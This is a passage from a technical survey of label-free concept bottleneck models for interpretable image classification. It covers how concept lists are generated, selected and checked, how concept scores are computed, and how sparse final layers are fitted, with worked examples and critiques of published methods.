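Functions with this kind of diminishing return are called submodular. Trying every possible set of 50 concepts would take far too long, so LaBo uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds whichever concept raises F the most until the set is full. If adding a concept never lowers a submodular function, the greedy result is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible score. F can fall because D is never positive, but adding log N to every D prevents this without changing which concepts are chosen, since every set ends up the same size.

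This invented example has three classes, four candidates for "goldfinch", a limit of two concepts, and α = β = 1. The two yellow phrases have a similarity of 0.9 to each other. Each has a similarity of 0.4 to the wings phrase and 0.3 to the beak phrase. The wings and beak phrases have a similarity of 0.5 to each other.

| Candidate | Shares of goldfinch, cardinal, crow | D | F as first choice | Change in F as second choice |
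|---|---|---|---|---|
| bright yellow body | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.64 | **1.96** | |
| yellow feathers | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | −0.80 | 1.80 | −0.70 |
| black wings with white bars | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | −0.90 | 1.40 | **−0.10** |
| short beak | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | −1.10 | 1.00 | −0.30 |

The first round selects "bright yellow body." In the second, "yellow feathers" is the most discriminative candidate left, but it would raise coverage by only 0.1. The wing and beak phrases would each raise coverage by 0.8, and the wing phrase is selected because it is more specific to goldfinches. Selecting by discriminability alone would have picked the two yellow phrases.

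Real shares are much more even than these. Average cosines of 0.28, 0.22 and 0.20 would give a D of −1.088, close to the three-class minimum of −1.099. The discriminability term therefore needs a large α to have any influence, and Yang and colleagues searched for the best weights separately for each dataset and training-set size.

They compared the full formula with simpler ways of choosing, averaging accuracy over eleven datasets:

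| Selection | 1 training image per class | 16 per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random candidates | 59.24 | 78.29 | 85.06 |
| Most similar to the class's images | 54.59 | 77.32 | 84.88 |
| Coverage only | 59.73 | 78.90 | 85.60 |
| Discriminability only | 60.99 | 77.90 | 85.31 |
| Both | 63.03 | 79.10 | 85.71 |

The formula beats random selection by almost four points with one image per class and by 0.65 points with all the images. Choosing the phrases most similar to a class's images is worse than choosing at random, probably because such phrases repeat one another or fit other classes equally well.

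Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the length of the list instead of the number of images. The choice of concepts affected accuracy much more when the list was short. They ranked concepts by how strongly the class names activated them and retrained their model on the highest-ranked ones. With only 50 of their 370 bird concepts, the ranked set reached 38.62% accuracy and a random set 10.92%. With 200 concepts, the random set did better, reaching 65.54% compared with 60.16% for the ranked set.

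Human ratings of LaBo's selection were mixed. Yang and colleagues took the five highest-weighted phrases for each of 20 classes per dataset and asked crowdworkers which photographs each phrase described. On average, workers matched selected phrases to 24.0% of the photographs of their own class, and randomly chosen phrases to 22.8%. Among the ten photographs that CLIP scored highest for each phrase, workers matched 14.1% with selection and 22.5% without. On ImageNet, selection improved both measures. Yang and colleagues think the selection formula favours specific phrases that are harder for CLIP to recognise. If so, CLIP may score a more informative list less reliably.

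### Databases, generated lists and ordinary words

Before researchers used language models to generate concepts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took theirs from ConceptNet. Oikarinen and colleagues built models from GPT-3 concepts and from ConceptNet concepts, using the same filters. The GPT-3 models were 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Places365 and ImageNet. On the bird dataset, the GPT-3 model reached 74.31% accuracy and the ConceptNet model 2.19%. ConceptNet works best with common single words, so for "great white shark" Oikarinen and colleagues had to look up "great", "white" and "shark" separately, and they found nothing useful for names like "Groove billed Ani".

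Yang and colleagues ran LaBo on ImageNet with phrases from GPT-3, Wikipedia and WordNet. With all the training images, GPT-3's phrases reached 83.97% accuracy, Wikipedia's 84.07% and WordNet's 83.93%. With one image per class, GPT-3's phrases led by about two points. Crowdworkers also rated them more factual and easier to match to images. In CLIP's text space, the phrases from Wikipedia and WordNet overlapped more with the class names, so they may help accuracy by standing in for the class name even after the name itself has been deleted.

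Another option is to skip class-specific concepts entirely and use common English words. Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025), in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, started from the 20,000 most common ones. They removed class names, the separate words within them, synonyms, broader categories and related species. For "tiger shark", for example, "tiger", "shark", "fish" and "animal" all had to go. On ImageNet, this general list beat a generated one with all four backbones they tried:

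| Backbone | 20,000 common words | Generated list |
|---|---|---|
| Swinv2-Base | 82.60 | 80.34 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 82.80 | 80.24 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 86.40 | 84.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.30 | 76.37 |

Sammani and colleagues blame spurious and hallucinated associations in generated lists, but their own algebra suggests a simpler explanation. Their model maps a classifier's image features into the space of a text encoder, without using CLIP. The weight between a concept and a class is the similarity of the two texts and is not learned. If f is the mapped image vector, C the matrix of concept vectors and U the matrix of class-name vectors, the class scores are f CᵀC Uᵀ. If CᵀC were the identity matrix, the scores would be the same as with no bottleneck. A long list of varied words may bring CᵀC closer to the identity than a shorter list on narrower subjects, whatever the quality of the individual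 words. Oikarinen and colleagues' generated list for ImageNet has about 4,500 concepts, less than a quarter as many.

The general list also produced strange explanations. For the class "drake", a male duck, the top concepts included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word with the musician. For "African grey", a parrot, they included "tanzania" and "purple". Sammani and colleagues report that wrong associations contribute only about 0.01% of the class score and that a list written for ImageNet produces far fewer.

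General vocabularies may also lack the details that separate similar species. Shi and colleagues trained a version of their model on captioned web images with a fixed vocabulary of 15,000 concepts and tested it on the birds without further training. It classified 36.3% correctly, compared with 62.3% for CLIP. Shi and colleagues suspect that the vocabulary covers too few relevant bird attributes.

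### Defects in published lists

Debole and colleagues examined the bird concept lists from three published methods, after each method had filtered its own list. Label-free CBM, Oikarinen and colleagues' method, had "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" (the hardness of diamond). LaBo's list included "song is a trill" and a phrase about being named after the painter Grandma Moses. VLG-CBM, a 2024 method that checks concepts with an object detector, still had "a loud caw" and "a trackpad or mouse".

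Label-free CBM's filters let through the concept "loud, rasping voice". The phrase is short and does not resemble the name of any species, and no filter tests whether a concept is visible. CLIP must respond to a phrase for it to be kept, but CLIP learned from web captions, which can mention a bird's call, so a photograph may match a phrase about sound.

Yang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to check LaBo's highest-weighted concepts for such defects. At least two of three workers judged 4.8% of the concepts to be non-visual and 8.0% to be nonsensical, and did not know words in 10.2%. These figures may understate the problem, because a worker can understand a phrase without knowing that it is false. For example, one of LaBo's top three concepts for the Barberton daisy gives the scientific name of the common dandelion, and one of its top three for frogs is "two short, sharp horns on its head".

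Other errors come from ambiguous class names. GPT-3 generated text about a bishop for "Bishop of Llandaff", a variety of dahlia, and about birds for the flower "bird of paradise". Yang and colleagues added the word "flower" to every prompt for that dataset, which helped but did not remove every ambiguity.

LaBo also lets near-duplicates through, because it selects concepts for one class at a time and its coverage term doesn't compare concepts across classes. On a dataset of skin lesions, the top concepts for melanoma include "dark brown or black in color", and those for ordinary moles include "dark brown or black color". A reader would learn little from either phrase about how the model distinguishes melanoma from an ordinary mole.

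Class names can also appear in the concept list as part of a longer phrase. LaBo replaces a class name with a general word such as "flower", and it deletes phrases that contain all the words of a name in a different order, such as "a cake made of carrot" for carrot cake. Label-free CBM relies on its similarity threshold, and its filtered ImageNet list still included "a poodle" even though the classes include toy and miniature poodles. Shi and colleagues' list, filtered in a similar way, still included "a sign that says barbershop". Their model once predicted "barbershop" largely because of that concept, although the photograph showed no such sign.

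Filters cannot add concepts that are missing from the list. Oikarinen and colleagues traced some ImageNet errors to missing concepts, including a barn spider that their model classified as a European garden spider. The patterns that separate such species are hard to put into words. The researchers suggest that generating concepts automatically would work best in collaboration with a human expert.

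### Running the prompts again

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompts produce a different list each time. Shi and colleagues measured this variation by generating concepts for CIFAR-100 five times with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Each run produced an average of 26.42 distinct concepts per class before filtering and 17.49 after.

To compare two lists, they paired up concepts whose text vectors had a cosine above 0.75, using each concept at most once. If lists of length a and b share m such pairs, their semantic Jaccard similarity is

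J = m / (a + b − m).

The score is 1 if every concept has a partner and 0 if none has. It averaged 0.48 over the ten possible pairs of lists. For two lists of equal length, that means about 65% of the concepts on each list have a partner on the other.

Accuracy changes little when the concept list is regenerated. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet list, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original. But the two models' explanations of the same photographs used partly different concepts and weights. For one image, "wipes" and "toiletries" contributed to both models' predictions, but by different amounts. Someone who reads only one explanation has no reason to suspect that a similarly accurate model, built the same way, would give a different one.

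This variation persists with newer language models. *Concepts in Motion* (2025), which applies concept bottlenecks to video, used GPT-5 to generate five different lists of more than 100 concepts, with one prompt for the whole dataset. Test accuracy varied only moderately between lists.

The size of the language model matters mainly when there are few training images. Yang and colleagues generated ImageNet concepts with four versions of GPT-3. With one training image per class, accuracy was 51.09% using the largest version's concepts and 43.12% using the smallest version's. With all the training images, it was 83.97% and 83.96%. With enough labelled images, the final layer can evidently compensate for a worse list, so accuracy is a poor way to compare prompts or language models.

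### Rating a list before training

Tapli and colleagues propose a way to check whether a concept list suits a dataset, using only the images, the list and a vision-language model. They expect a few concepts to stand out clearly for each image if the list is suitable, and all the concepts to match about equally badly if it isn't.

They compute the cosine between an image and every concept, then standardise the scores using their mean and standard deviation over the training data. They keep the image's 100 highest scores, c₁ to c₁₀₀, so that lists of different lengths are easier to compare. The softmax function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1, and the entropy H measures how evenly they are spread:

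pⱼ = exp(cⱼ) / Σ exp(cₖ),  H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.

The list's rating is the entropy H averaged over all images, and lower is better. A second version averages the scores of all images in a class before computing the entropy, to measure how relevant the concepts are to the classes.

With a list of four concepts, if an image's standardised scores are 2, 0, 0 and 0, the shares are 0.71 for the first concept and 0.096 for each of the others, and H is 0.92. If the scores are 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares lie between 0.21 and 0.29, and H is 1.38. The maximum value of H is log 4, or about 1.39, for four concepts and log 100, or about 4.61, for 100 concepts.

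Tapli and colleagues compared lists of relevant concepts with terms from Wikipedia's article on Roman law and with random strings of letters. GPT-3 generated the relevant concepts for Places365 and the 100-class version of ImageNet, while those for the birds were human-written attributes. This check is useful because some bottlenecks classify about as well with the Roman-law terms as with the relevant concepts. The main results use SAIL, a vision-language model whose scores are more spread out than CLIP's.

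| List | ImageNet-100 | Places365 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant concepts | 3.660 | 3.077 | 4.305 |
| Roman-law terms | 4.504 | 4.505 | 4.491 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.566 | 4.553 |

The exponential of H is the number of equally strong concepts that would produce the same entropy. On Places365 it is about 22 for the relevant list and 90 for the Roman law list, while on the CUB bird images it is about 74 and 89. GPT-3 cannot have caused the small gap on CUB, since people wrote that list. Many of the attributes, such as "black eye" or "solid wing", fit a large share of birds, so few of them stand out in any one photograph.

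The check barely works with CLIP, which most label-free bottlenecks use. On ImageNet-100, relevant concepts scored 4.479 and Roman-law terms 4.480. The order reversed on the birds, with 4.456 for the real attributes and 4.422 for Roman law, and it reversed very slightly on Places365. FLAIR, another vision-language model, also rated Roman law as slightly more suitable for ImageNet-100 than the relevant list. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, but their numbers for CLIP and FLAIR do not support this. Random strings did get the worst rating on all three datasets with both models, so the check can at least detect gibberish.

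List length may explain part of even that result. The top 100 scores from a long list all come from the extreme end of the distribution, where they lie close together, and this raises the entropy. The bird list has 370 entries and the list of random strings has 2,500. If scores followed a standard normal distribution, the top 100 would have an entropy of about 4.42 for the bird list and 4.51 for the random strings, whatever the words were. The lists' ratings differ by 0.086 with CLIP, about what length alone would produce, and by 0.248 with SAIL, which length cannot fully explain.

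Tapli and colleagues also tried using the entropy to filter a list. They mixed bird attributes with random words in a ratio of three to one and repeatedly deleted the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random words made up 17.9% of the deletions, compared with 13.7% when they deleted concepts at random. Both figures are puzzling, because deleting at random from a list that is one-quarter random words should remove a random word about 25% of the time. Based on these numbers, the entropy is a poor guide to which individual concepts to remove.

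## Computing concept scores and training the concept layer

Once there is a concept list, the next step is to give every image a score for every concept. In most label-free bottlenecks this takes a single matrix multiplication. If the backbone turns image x into a vector f(x) with d entries, the concept scores are

g(x) = W f(x),

where W, the concept layer, is a matrix with one row of d weights per concept. Each score is the dot product of f(x) with that concept's row. Methods differ mainly in where they get the rows. Some copy them from CLIP's text encoder, while others train them to reproduce CLIP's scores or an object detector's output.

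### Using CLIP's similarities directly

The cheapest method uses CLIP as the backbone and its text vectors as the rows. In the CLIP version of their post-hoc bottleneck, Yuksekgonul and colleagues encode the word "stripes" and use the resulting vector as the row for stripes. If cᵢ is the vector for concept i, the score is

gᵢ(x) = (f(x) · cᵢ) / ‖cᵢ‖².

This is the CLIP cosine multiplied by ‖f(x)‖ / ‖cᵢ‖. The final layer can compensate for the length of cᵢ because it is the same for every image. The length of f(x) varies between images, and a longer vector pushes an image's scores further from zero on every concept. In LaBo, Yang and colleagues use the plain dot product f(x) · cᵢ. Both formulas reduce to the cosine when all vectors have length 1.

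Neither method trains a concept layer, so adding a concept only requires encoding one more phrase. This helps when labelled images are scarce. With one training image per class, LaBo averaged 63.35% accuracy over eleven datasets, while a linear classifier on the same image vectors averaged 51.69%. With all the training images, the linear classifier was more accurate by about 1.7 percentage points.

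Concept scores can be computed by direct similarity only if the backbone is CLIP's image encoder or a similar model trained jointly with a text encoder. An ordinary network's features do not share a space with text vectors, so their dot product with the vector for "stripes" would be meaningless.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues' other method, which learns concepts from a separate annotated collection, works with any backbone. For each concept, they run images with and without it through the backbone and train a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. The vector perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's row. For CIFAR-100, they took 170 concepts, such as snow, stripes and blurriness, from a general collection called Broden. For skin lesions, they took eight clinical concepts from a separate dermatology dataset.

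This method suits fields where CLIP is unreliable and experts can annotate a few dozen examples per concept. In bird classification, an original concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many annotations to reach similar accuracy. The version with CLIP text vectors was more accurate on CIFAR-100 (60.0% versus 52.0%), but it used 527 concepts instead of 170, which may explain the difference.

### Training a projection to match CLIP

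Label-free CBM was designed for people who already have a good classifier and want to explain it rather than replace its backbone with CLIP. Oikarinen and colleagues learn the concept layer's weights W so that each unit's output rises and falls across the training images in the same pattern as CLIP's similarity to its concept. After training, the model no longer needs CLIP.

The method grew out of a tool for naming the units of a trained network. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, name a unit in three steps:

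1. Compute a matrix P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the dot product of CLIP's vectors for image i and concept j.
2. Record the unit's output on every image.
3. Compare this list of outputs with each column of P, and name the unit after the concept whose column matches best.

CLIP-Dissect can use images without concept labels, whereas an earlier tool, Network Dissection, relied on images in which people had labelled the concepts pixel by pixel. CLIP-Dissect named all the units in five layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, in four minutes. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 randomly chosen units and found that the names were a good match for 65.5% of them.

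Label-free CBM reverses the third step by naming each unit in advance, then adjusting the unit's weights until its outputs match the column for that name. This requires a similarity measure that gradient descent can optimise. The best measure in CLIP-Dissect, SoftWPMI, compares how well a concept fits the images that most activate a unit with how well it fits images in general. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, SoftWPMI is not differentiable, so they designed a differentiable measure called "cos cubed".

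### How cos cubed works

For one concept, let q be the list of the unit's outputs on N images and p the list of CLIP's similarities for the same images. Standardise both lists by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation:

q̄ᵢ = (qᵢ − mean(q)) / sd(q),  p̄ᵢ = (pᵢ − mean(p)) / sd(p).

The cosine between q̄ and p̄ is the ordinary correlation, Σ q̄ᵢp̄ᵢ / N. Cos cubed raises every entry to the third power before taking the cosine:

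sim(q, p) = Σ q̄ᵢ³ p̄ᵢ³ / √(Σ q̄ᵢ⁶ · Σ p̄ᵢ⁶).

The result lies between −1 and 1 and equals 1 when the two standardised lists are identical. The training loss is minus the sum of these similarities over all concepts.

Cubing the scores gives images with extreme scores far more weight. If the unit and CLIP agree exactly, an image two standard deviations above the mean contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the sum in an ordinary correlation, and an image half a standard deviation above contributes 0.25, a ratio of 16. With the cube, the contributions are 64 and about 0.016, a ratio of 4,096. This makes sense for a concept that appears in only a few images, because CLIP's small differences among the others are mostly irrelevant. An odd power also preserves the sign, whereas squaring would treat a score far below the mean like one far above it.

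The following invented example compares two candidate units for "yellow belly" on five photographs. The values are already standardised.

| Photograph | CLIP | Unit A | Unit B | CLIP cubed | A cubed | B cubed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch from the front | 1.75 | 1.75 | 0.50 | 5.36 | 5.36 | 0.13 |
| Goldfinch from behind | 0.50 | −0.75 | 1.75 | 0.13 | −0.42 | 5.36 |
| Crow | −0.75 | 0.50 | −0.75 | −0.42 | 0.13 | −0.42 |
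| Gull | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Cardinal | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.42 |

Both units have a correlation of 0.69 with CLIP, so ordinary correlation does not distinguish them. With the cubed values, the products add up to 28.97 for unit A and 1.87 for unit B. Dividing by 29.27, the product of the two lengths, gives similarities of 0.99 and 0.06. Unit B's low score is appropriate because the unit responds most to the bird whose belly is out of view.

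However, unit A also ranks a crow above a goldfinch, and this hardly lowers its similarity because one photograph contributes almost the entire sum. A high cos cubed therefore shows that a unit agrees with CLIP on the most extreme images, but it is much weaker evidence of agreement on ordinary ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measure by using it in CLIP-Dissect to name the output units of an ImageNet classifier, where the correct name for each unit is its class. On average over four sets of images, CLIP-Dissect named 63.33% of the units correctly with cos cubed, 76.78% with SoftWPMI and 10.38% with plain cosine. Some of the gain over plain cosine may come from standardising rather than cubing, because plain cosine, as Oikarinen and Weng define it, does not subtract the means first.

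The loss has one term per concept, and each term depends only on that concept's row of W. Training therefore solves a separate problem for each concept, and the loss does not penalize two units for responding to the same images. If CLIP scores "yellow belly" and "yellow throat" almost identically across the training set, the two units will learn to produce almost identical activations.

### The 0.45 cutoff, and what training costs

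Oikarinen and colleagues' fifth filter uses cos cubed to measure how well each concept's unit matches CLIP, and it deletes concepts that score below 0.45. In the example above, it would keep unit A and remove unit B.

A unit can fail because the backbone's features don't contain the information, or because CLIP's scores for the concept may be mostly noise. The second is likely for "a coffee mug", one of the CIFAR-10 concepts that the cutoff removed. The cutoff measures agreement with CLIP, so it cannot detect cases where CLIP is consistently wrong and the unit reproduces its mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues nevertheless describe its purpose as making sure that the concepts are truthful.

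Most of the computation goes into running CLIP and the backbone once over the training images and saving their outputs. Learning the rest of the model from these outputs took under four hours on every dataset, using one Nvidia P100 graphics card. Trying a new concept list on the same images only requires encoding the new phrases and retraining W. W is still manageable for ImageNet, with about 9.2 million weights connecting ResNet-50's 2,048 features to 4,505 concepts.

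Label-free CBM suits users who have a large collection of everyday images and want to keep a particular backbone. For small medical datasets that already have concept labels, Oikarinen and colleagues recommend methods that use those labels.

### Labels from an object detector

A detector can check whether a concept appears somewhere in an image, instead of comparing a phrase with the whole picture. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, use Grounding DINO, a detector that takes a phrase and draws boxes around the matching parts of an image. They generate candidate concepts for each class in the same way as Label-free CBM, then build the concept labels as follows:

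1. For an image of class y, give the detector the candidate concepts for class y. It returns boxes, each with a concept and a confidence.
2. Discard boxes with a confidence of 0.15 or less.
3. Delete any concept that has no remaining box in any training image.
4. Label a concept 1 for an image if at least one of its boxes remains, and 0 otherwise.

The concept layer then learns to predict these labels from the backbone's features. If o is the label and a is the predicted probability that the concept is present, the binary cross-entropy loss for that concept is

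−[o log a + (1 − o) log(1 − a)].

When the label is 1, the loss is 0.11 for a prediction of 0.9 and 2.30 for a prediction of 0.1. Srivastava and colleagues average this loss over the training images. Unlike cos cubed, it penalises mistakes on ordinary and extreme images equally. Most labels are 0, so a unit could achieve a low average loss by almost always predicting that the concept is absent. The researchers rescale the loss to offset this imbalance.

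They also crop some training images to a randomly chosen box and change the label so that only that box's concept is present. A crop around a belly should train the unit to respond to the belly instead of the rest of the bird. But the new label can be wrong, because a crop around a "small round body" may also contain a yellow belly, which the new label marks as absent. The benefit was also small. On birds, class accuracy was 75.73% without crops, 75.83% when they cropped with a probability of 0.2, and 72.29% when they always cropped.

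### How the class label enters the concept labels

VLG-CBM has a less obvious problem, because it queries each image only for the concepts of its own class. If S(y) is the candidate list for class y, the label for concept j on an image of class y is

oⱼ = 1 if j is in S(y) and the detector finds j with a confidence above 0.15, and oⱼ = 0 otherwise.

The first condition depends on the class label alone. Suppose the language model listed "yellow belly" for the goldfinch but not for the yellow warbler. The detector never checks warbler photographs for a yellow belly, so they all get the label 0, even when the bird has one. To fit these labels, the "yellow belly" unit has to give goldfinches high scores and warblers low ones, so it partly becomes a goldfinch detector.

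The effect is strongest for a concept on only one class's list. If the detector finds the concept in 95% of that class's images, a unit that recognises the class will match 95% of the labels for that class and 100% of the labels for every other class. This shortcut works less well for concepts shared by many classes, but a unit can still do well by recognising the classes whose lists include the concept. Some of VLG-CBM's classification accuracy may therefore come from class information in its concept labels.

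Querying the detector for every concept in every image would remove this problem but require far more queries. It would probably also add false detections, since the detector would search each bird photograph for hundreds of features that the bird lacks. The low threshold already lets doubtful boxes through, which may be how "a loud caw" survived in the published bird list, if the detector drew a box around a crow.

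Srivastava and colleagues ran their experiments on a server with a single Nvidia 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. The detector is needed only to make the training labels, so it does not slow down the finished classifier. The method works best for concepts that have a definite location, such as parts of an animal, and is less suited to properties of a whole scene.

A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can replace the detector. A researcher shows it a photograph, asks whether each concept is visible, and trains the concept layer on the answers with the same cross-entropy loss. Such a model can also judge things without a clear outline, such as weather or lighting. The main obstacle is the number of questions, because ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts and more than a million images, has over 4.5 billion image–concept pairs. Asking only about the concepts of each image's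 class would make this practical, but the concept labels would then depend on the class label again.

### Concept scores without CLIP

Sammani and colleagues object to using CLIP to supervise another network's concept layer because the resulting explanations reflect CLIP's similarity scores, which may differ from what the original classifier learned. The explanations may also inherit CLIP's flaws, such as its tendency to make errors when a picture contains written words.

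Their alternative, TextUnlock, connects a frozen classifier to a text encoder that was trained only on text. The two parts start with unrelated spaces, so Sammani and colleagues train a small network to translate between them:

1. The classifier turns an image into features f and its usual class probabilities o₁, …, o_K.
2. The small network maps f to a vector f̃ in the text encoder's space.
3. The text encoder turns each class name into a vector u_k, using the prompt "an image of a" followed by the name.
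4. The cosines s_k between f̃ and the class vectors, after a softmax, give a second set of class probabilities.

Training changes only the small network, and it makes the second set of probabilities match the first by minimising

L = −Σ o_k log( exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j) ).

Training requires images and class names but no class labels, because the classifier's own output is the target. After training, the score for any concept is the cosine between f̃ and the concept's text vector. Across 40 ImageNet classifiers, the translation lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, and each training run used a single consumer graphics card.

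Matching the class probabilities does not guarantee that the concept scores describe the image. The text vectors have 384 entries and ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the class vectors almost certainly span the whole space. Any concept vector c can then be written as a weighted sum of class vectors, c = Σ a_k u_k. With all vectors scaled to length 1, the concept score is

f̃ · c = Σ a_k (f̃ · u_k) = Σ a_k s_k.

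Suppose the vector for "yellow belly" were 0.5 times the goldfinch vector plus 0.4 times the warbler vector. An image with a similarity of 0.8 to goldfinch and 0.5 to warbler would score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, whether or not the bird's belly was visible.

The same algebra can apply to CLIP, but CLIP learned its image vectors from pictures paired with a huge variety of texts, whereas TextUnlock's only training signal is the classifier's class probabilities. If training fully succeeds, two photographs with the same class probabilities will get almost the same concept scores, even if only one shows a yellow belly. The probabilities carry some visual information, since a goldfinch photographed in poor light may get a small probability for other dark-looking birds. But the text encoder determines which words go with which classes, and it was never trained on images.

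In one of Sammani and colleagues' examples, the top concept for a photograph of a dumbbell was "lift arm on the side". They take this as evidence of a known bias, in which classifiers associate dumbbells with the arms that usually hold them in training photographs. But the text encoder alone could also produce this result, because texts about dumbbells often mention lifting. It evidently made a similar association for the duck class "drake", whose top concepts included "Rihanna", a singer often mentioned with the rapper Drake.

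When there are few classes, the loss also leaves most of f̃ unconstrained. EuroSAT has ten classes, so their vectors span at most ten of the 384 dimensions. A concept vector that points mostly in the other directions gets a score that training did not constrain. TextUnlock therefore suits someone who wants to explore a specialised classifier without using CLIP or collecting labels, provided they treat its concepts as associations with the predicted classes, not as detected features.

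### Explaining CLIP's own zero-shot predictions

The methods above produce scores for a bottleneck with a fixed set of classes, although TextUnlock can also get its final layer from text. EZPC, a method from 2026, instead rewrites CLIP's zero-shot classification in terms of concepts, so it can explain predictions for classes that were absent from training. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, learn a matrix A with one column per concept. They multiply both the image vector v and the class-name vector t by A, which gives two lists of concept scores, vA and tA. The class score is the dot product of these lists:

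score = Σⱼ (vA)ⱼ (tA)ⱼ.

Each term is one concept's contribution, and it is large when the image and the class name both score highly on that concept. The contributions add up exactly to the class score.

Ozdemir and colleagues start with the concepts' CLIP text vectors as the columns of A. They then minimise a matching loss plus λ times a reconstruction loss, where λ is a setting. The matching loss is the average squared difference between A and its starting values, which keeps each column close to the concept it is named after. The reconstruction loss measures how far the new class probabilities are from CLIP's.

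The two goals conflict, since raising λ made EZPC more accurate but made its explanations worse. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, Ozdemir and colleagues trained on 80 classes and combined the accuracies on familiar and new classes with a harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. CLIP scored 69.3%. EZPC scored 35.8% with λ = 0.01, 68.2% with λ = 1 and 69.2% with λ = 100. For an indigo bunting, a blue songbird, the top concepts with λ = 1 included "a vibrant blue color" and "a small songbird". With λ = 100, the top concept was "a whiptail lizard", and "a radiator cap" was fourth.

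The class score equals v(AAᵀ)tᵀ, so EZPC reproduces CLIP exactly whenever AAᵀ is the identity matrix. A has a column for each of EZPC's thousands of concepts but only 1,024 rows, one for each entry in the CLIP vectors used in these experiments. With more columns than rows, infinitely many choices of A make AAᵀ the identity, including some whose columns correspond to no concept. The reconstruction loss is the same for all of them, so only the matching loss and the starting values keep the columns linked to their named concepts.

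Even with λ = 1, some top concepts are absent from the image. The top ten for a photograph of the sea included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard". The class name supplies one of the two factors in each product, so a concept that CLIP's text encoder associates strongly with "sea" can rank highly even if the image matches it only moderately. The average explanation for the cardinal, computed from nine photographs, included "a pack of dholes" (dholes are wild dogs). Ozdemir and colleagues call the explanations faithful by construction because the contributions make up the class score. The contributions do make up the score, but a high contribution does not show that CLIP detected the concept in the image.

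Another test used photographs of indigo buntings, with the bird's outline marked, to check whether concepts point to the right part of an image. The strongest response to "a blue-gray body" fell on the bird in 96.7% of photographs, compared with 1.7% for "a red face", which this species does not have. The test covers only one species and two concepts, and a body takes up most of a bird. A unit that responded to birds in general would do just as well on "a blue-gray body".

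EZPC's main practical advantages are speed and flexibility. On an Nvidia H100 graphics card, it took 5.90 milliseconds per image, compared with 5.77 for plain CLIP. Two earlier methods, SpLiCE and Z-CBM, took 339 and 542 milliseconds because they solve an optimisation problem for every image. A matrix trained on the 100 ImageNet classes also worked on the CUB birds without retraining, with 46.1% accuracy against CLIP's 47.1%. The loss was larger on the full ImageNet, at about five points of combined accuracy. EZPC therefore suits people who already use CLIP with a changing set of classes and can accept some loss of accuracy to get a concept-by-concept breakdown.

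## Fitting the final layer and reading its explanations

Once every training image has its concept scores, the last step is to learn how much each score should count for each class. As in the goldfinch example, a class's total is the sum of the scores times their weights, but with a constant added. With thousands of concepts, a person can follow this sum only if a few terms make up most of it. Label-free CBM therefore forces most of the weights to zero, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

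### A sparse linear layer

With the concept layer already fixed, Oikarinen and colleagues choose the weights W and constants b that minimise

Σ CE(W g(xᵢ) + b, yᵢ) + λ [ α ‖W‖₁ + (1 − α) ½ ‖W‖² ].

Here g(xᵢ) is the list of concept scores for image i, yᵢ is its class, and CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. ‖W‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖W‖² the sum of their squares. Statisticians call this pair of penalties the elastic net. λ sets their overall strength and α divides it between them. (Oikarinen and colleagues print the second term without the square, but the usual form, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues also use, includes it.)

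The absolute-value penalty produces the zero weights. Shrinking a weight by 0.01 reduces this penalty by the same amount whether the weight is large or tiny, so a concept keeps a nonzero weight only if it lowers the classification loss by more than it adds to the penalty. With the squared penalty, the reduction gets smaller as a weight approaches zero, so weights shrink but rarely reach zero.

The squared penalty matters mostly for concepts that duplicate each other. Suppose "yellow belly" and "yellow throat" have identical scores on every image. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same predictions as weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the absolute values add up to 1 in both cases. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the squared penalty favours sharing the weight. Oikarinen and colleagues set α to 0.99, which makes this preference slight. If one of two similar concepts predicts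 the class slightly better, it may receive all the weight, so a concept with zero weight may still be relevant to the class.

"Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models" sets λ to leave 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, and reports that decisions were still interpretable and accuracy was still good at this level. Later papers call the average number of nonzero weights per class the number of effective concepts, or NEC. The ImageNet model has about 4.5 million weights, of which 34,550 are nonzero.

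Without the sparsity constraint, the explanations become almost useless. Oikarinen and colleagues show a dense model's explanation for a photograph of a toy poodle. The ten largest contributions account for almost none of the class total, and the rest comes from 4,512 other features, summed in a single bar.

### LaBo's positive weights

In LaBo, Yang and colleagues pass the weights through a softmax instead of penalising them. If v(y, c) is the learned number for class y and concept c, the weight is

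w(y, c) = exp(v(y, c)) / Σ exp(v(y, k)), summed over all concepts k.

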